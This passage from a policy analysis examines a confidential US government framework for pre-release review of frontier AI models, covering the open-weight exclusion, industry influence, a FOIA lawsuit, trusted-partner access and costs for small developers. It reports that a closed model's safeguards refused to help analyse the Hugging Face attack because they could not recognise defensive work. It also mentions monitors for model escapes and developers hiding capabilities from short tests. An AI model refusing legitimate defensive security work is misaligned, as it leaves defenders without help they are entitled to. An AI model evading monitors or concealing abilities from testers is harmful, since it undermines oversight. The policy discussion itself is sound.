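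Supporters of open models also say these models increase competition and security. In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies published a letter warning against "premature restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. They argued that attackers can breach closed models too, and that outsiders may be unable to see how those models fail. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic signed, although Sam Altman said he was glad to see the letter. The companies involved have commercial interests in the dispute, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models.

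The best evidence for the security argument comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify the work as defensive. Staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and quickly contained the attack. The episode shows that defenders can benefit from open models, but not that a test before release would have kept GLM 5.2 from them.

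The best open models are also not yet as capable as the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August, which helps explain why officials might spend their limited time on closed models. But Epoch AI estimates that the gap is only about four months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so an open model of similar overall ability could appear around the start of January 2027. The gap in hacking ability could be shorter or longer than that average.

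The main argument against the exclusion is that developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities, yet the framework reportedly provides it only for closed models. The exclusion also lets developers avoid review by publishing their weights. Few leading American companies would do this with a model that earns them billions, but a smaller company with little revenue to protect might.

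Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that excluding open models could give Chinese developers a boost. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. A voluntary review alone is unlikely to affect that competition much, but a 30-day wait that applied only to closed American models could help their rivals catch up.

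Dario Amodei wants mandatory reviews of both kinds of model, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. A law requiring these reviews could bind an American company or a cloud provider that hosts a Chinese model in the United States, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in China from publishing weights on a foreign website.

The US government has also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials have discussed trade restrictions and a public advisory against using Chinese models, according to Axios. These measures could protect American customers from insecure products but would do little to stop a criminal abroad who has downloaded the weights.

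Government testers can also download a Chinese open model on the day it comes out, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. This gives defenders an early warning, though too late to change the release. For American open-weight developers, it would be better to let them request a review and to expect one before they publish a model with major new hacking or biological abilities. On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was already considering extending the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.

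### Who saw the draft, and who came to the briefing?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear to have had the most influence on the framework. They commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios. A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies but didn't name them.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* seems to contradict this. It reported on 4 August, before the briefing, that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Both accounts could be true if the companies had commented on an earlier draft but had not received the finished version, though this is a guess because neither account describes what the companies had read.

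Press accounts of who attended the briefing also conflict. That evening, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" had attended. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* described a briefing with only a handful of firms. Two days later, one of Nolan's sources also said only a handful of companies had attended.

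A month after the briefing, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. The word "generally" allows for a few exceptions. Axios also referred to more than one staff-level meeting, so sources who attended different sessions may have seen different people there.

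Some smaller companies probably attended, but none of these accounts names one or describes a change that one obtained. Any that did attend were hearing about a document the White House had already called complete, which gave them much less influence than commenting on a draft would have.

Open models had powerful advocates at the White House. Nvidia's staff joined the meetings, where officials and companies discussed open models. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a longtime supporter of open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. But Nvidia can't speak for a 40-person developer worried about paying for an audit or handing over its only valuable asset.

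Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the public could not see which organisations were shaping the framework. In October two Democratic senators asked the administration about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Meetings on the later White House Accord have been just as narrow. CNA reported that officials met only the accord's six signatories on 3 December.

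### The campaign to publish the framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the text of the White House AI framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but wanted to know the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details.

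The signatories argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules without having seen the administration's.

The White House has defended the secrecy by saying that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Officials have also said that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued more generally that the framework must be flexible because a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

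There is good reason to keep the test questions classified, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, accepted that argument but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The concern about changes is weak, since officials could publish a dated description of the program and update it after each revision.

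#### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Arthur Rothrock, who runs a company that makes AI software for lawyers, supported the suit in a sworn statement (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*).

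The government handed over 132 pages in September. They revealed very little, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The Information reported that on 30 October the government refused to release the main documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

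When it refused, the government had to list the records it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes a list of 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government identified a draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one, as the record covering the scheme's legal authority.

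The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. But when asked about publication in early August, a White House official told Axios that the administration didn't have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, which suggests that the framework wasn't classified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, but the government claimed it couldn't separate out anything suitable for release.

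It also claimed that the framework was privileged, citing protections for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the text, argued in August that the agencies carrying out the framework had no executive privilege. His argument is strongest if the framework is a final policy that agencies now apply, because the protection for deliberations mainly covers discussions before a decision. In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims. The White House had not published the text by early December.

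### How companies become trusted partners

The same list of records contains the best public evidence on trusted partners. It includes 28 records from 25 June to 17 September that identified partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Nearly all were emails to AI companies. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

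The earliest date fits the late June release of GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by the White House, so some of the emails may predate the framework's completion by more than a month. The emails support the allegation in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) that officials decide who gets new models. They are weaker evidence for its claim that officials decide which models companies may release at all, because clearing a customer to use a model differs from approving its release.

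Starting with customer lists is practical because the developer already has contracts with these organisations and can give them access quickly. But it favours companies that buy a lot of AI over those most in need of protection. A small water utility may run old, vulnerable software and have no contract with OpenAI. The volunteers who maintain widely used free software may not be customers of any AI developer.

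Officials could correct this by publishing the criteria for becoming a partner. The criteria might include how many people would suffer if an organisation's systems failed, how quickly it could repair them and how well it could protect its access to the model. The partners' names could stay secret, because a list would show thieves where to look for an unreleased model.

Small organisations don't all need direct access. An industry body or government team could use the model to search for flaws on behalf of hundreds of utilities and send each one its own results. This would add far fewer accounts for the developer to protect than giving every utility access. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation in Project Glasswing, which shows how one organisation can represent many small software projects.

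It is still unclear whether foreign governments can be partners, and no published rule covers whether AI developers can get early access to their rivals' models. Developers have a good defensive reason to want early access, as Hugging Face's experience shows, but they could also use the models' answers to improve their own products. Letting them use the models only to search their own systems for flaws would reduce that risk.

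### Should smaller firms have a larger role?

A developer that is too small or too far behind for a review today may qualify for one later. Before it plans a launch, it needs to know how the government will protect its model and how long a review might take. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme. If so, secrecy could keep testers from seeing the models they know least about.

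Secrecy also helps the companies that already have the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. A large developer can fit the review into its schedule, prepare the secure environment and choose suitable partners in advance. A smaller one might learn of a requirement a month before launch, when it has already spent its money and promised the product to customers.

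The cost of testing makes this worse. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their most basic independent audit at $300,000 to $600,000. That would be 2% to 4% of Tarnbrook's annual revenue but less than 0.01% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Smaller firms therefore have reason to help write the rules, even if they expect some to be expensive.

Less evidence supports the worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. Banks or hospitals that have to justify their purchases could plausibly prefer them, but reviews can stay secret, so buyers may not know which models have been reviewed. The worry would become more serious if companies started advertising their reviews or public agencies started asking for them in contracts.

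The case for keeping the list of developers short is strongest for reviews. The government's civilian testers are already short of money and staff, and testing weak models leaves them less time for dangerous ones. Most small developers also pose little risk, and making them all prepare secure test environments and answer officials' questions would use up money they could spend on ordinary security.

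The risk of leaks is another reason to limit access to unreleased models and classified tests, but not a good reason to limit consultation on the rules. A company can comment on a deadline, a confidentiality clause or a definition without seeing anyone's model or the secret test questions. The possible burden on small firms is also a reason to consult them, since they know best what they could afford.

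### What would help?

The European Union's Code of Practice already lets small and medium-sized developers follow simpler procedures, avoid some reporting duties and ask the Commission's AI Office for support with external evaluation. EU law generally counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in annual turnover, so Tarnbrook would qualify.

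Lighter paperwork is sensible, but Tarnbrook's model should still have to pass the same tests of hacking ability and safeguards as a model from Google, because the company's small size doesn't make the model less dangerous. The Act makes less allowance for small developers in its fines. The maximum for Tarnbrook would be €15 million, about as much as it earns in a year. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a cautious investor would still take the maximum into account.

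The AI Act also requires EU countries to give small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Joining one could save Tarnbrook legal fees and reveal a compliance problem early. It wouldn't show whether the model could escape from a technical sandbox or break into a network, and regulators may not have the staff or equipment to find out.

Public test facilities would help more with that problem. A small developer could bring its model to a secure site with prepared networks, specialist graders and monitors that detect escapes. UK AISI's free testing software provides some of the tools, but a company still needs computers and people who can use the software properly. A shared site would cost public money and might attract thieves, because it would hold several companies' unreleased models. Letting developers keep the weights on their own machines, as many testers already do, would reduce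 that risk.

Governments could also replace size thresholds with a short capability test. They would use computation, early benchmark scores and unusual claims by the developer to decide which models to test, and only models that did well would get a full review. If 40 developers each submitted a model for a two-day test and five went on to a 30-day review, a test team would need 230 days. Reviewing all 40 for 30 days each would take 1,200 days. The short test would miss some abilities, especially if a developer tried to hide them, so officials would need to check a few low-scoring models at random.

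This arrangement would cover Tarnbrook because of its hacking ability, but not most other companies of its size. It would also work for open-weight models, whose developers would have to take the test before publishing anything. Revenue could still determine who pays. Large developers would pay for their own reviews, and public funds or an industry levy would pay for those of small developers.

Publishing the framework is the easiest improvement and would not need a new law. The public part could explain who can apply, what counts as state of the art, when the 30 days begin, how officials protect a model and who can see it. A classified annex could hold the test questions and the exact threshold. The June 2026 order already works this way, with a public text that calls for secret benchmarks. The coalition also accepts some secrecy in its letter, so the dispute is about which parts of a seven-page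 document should be public.
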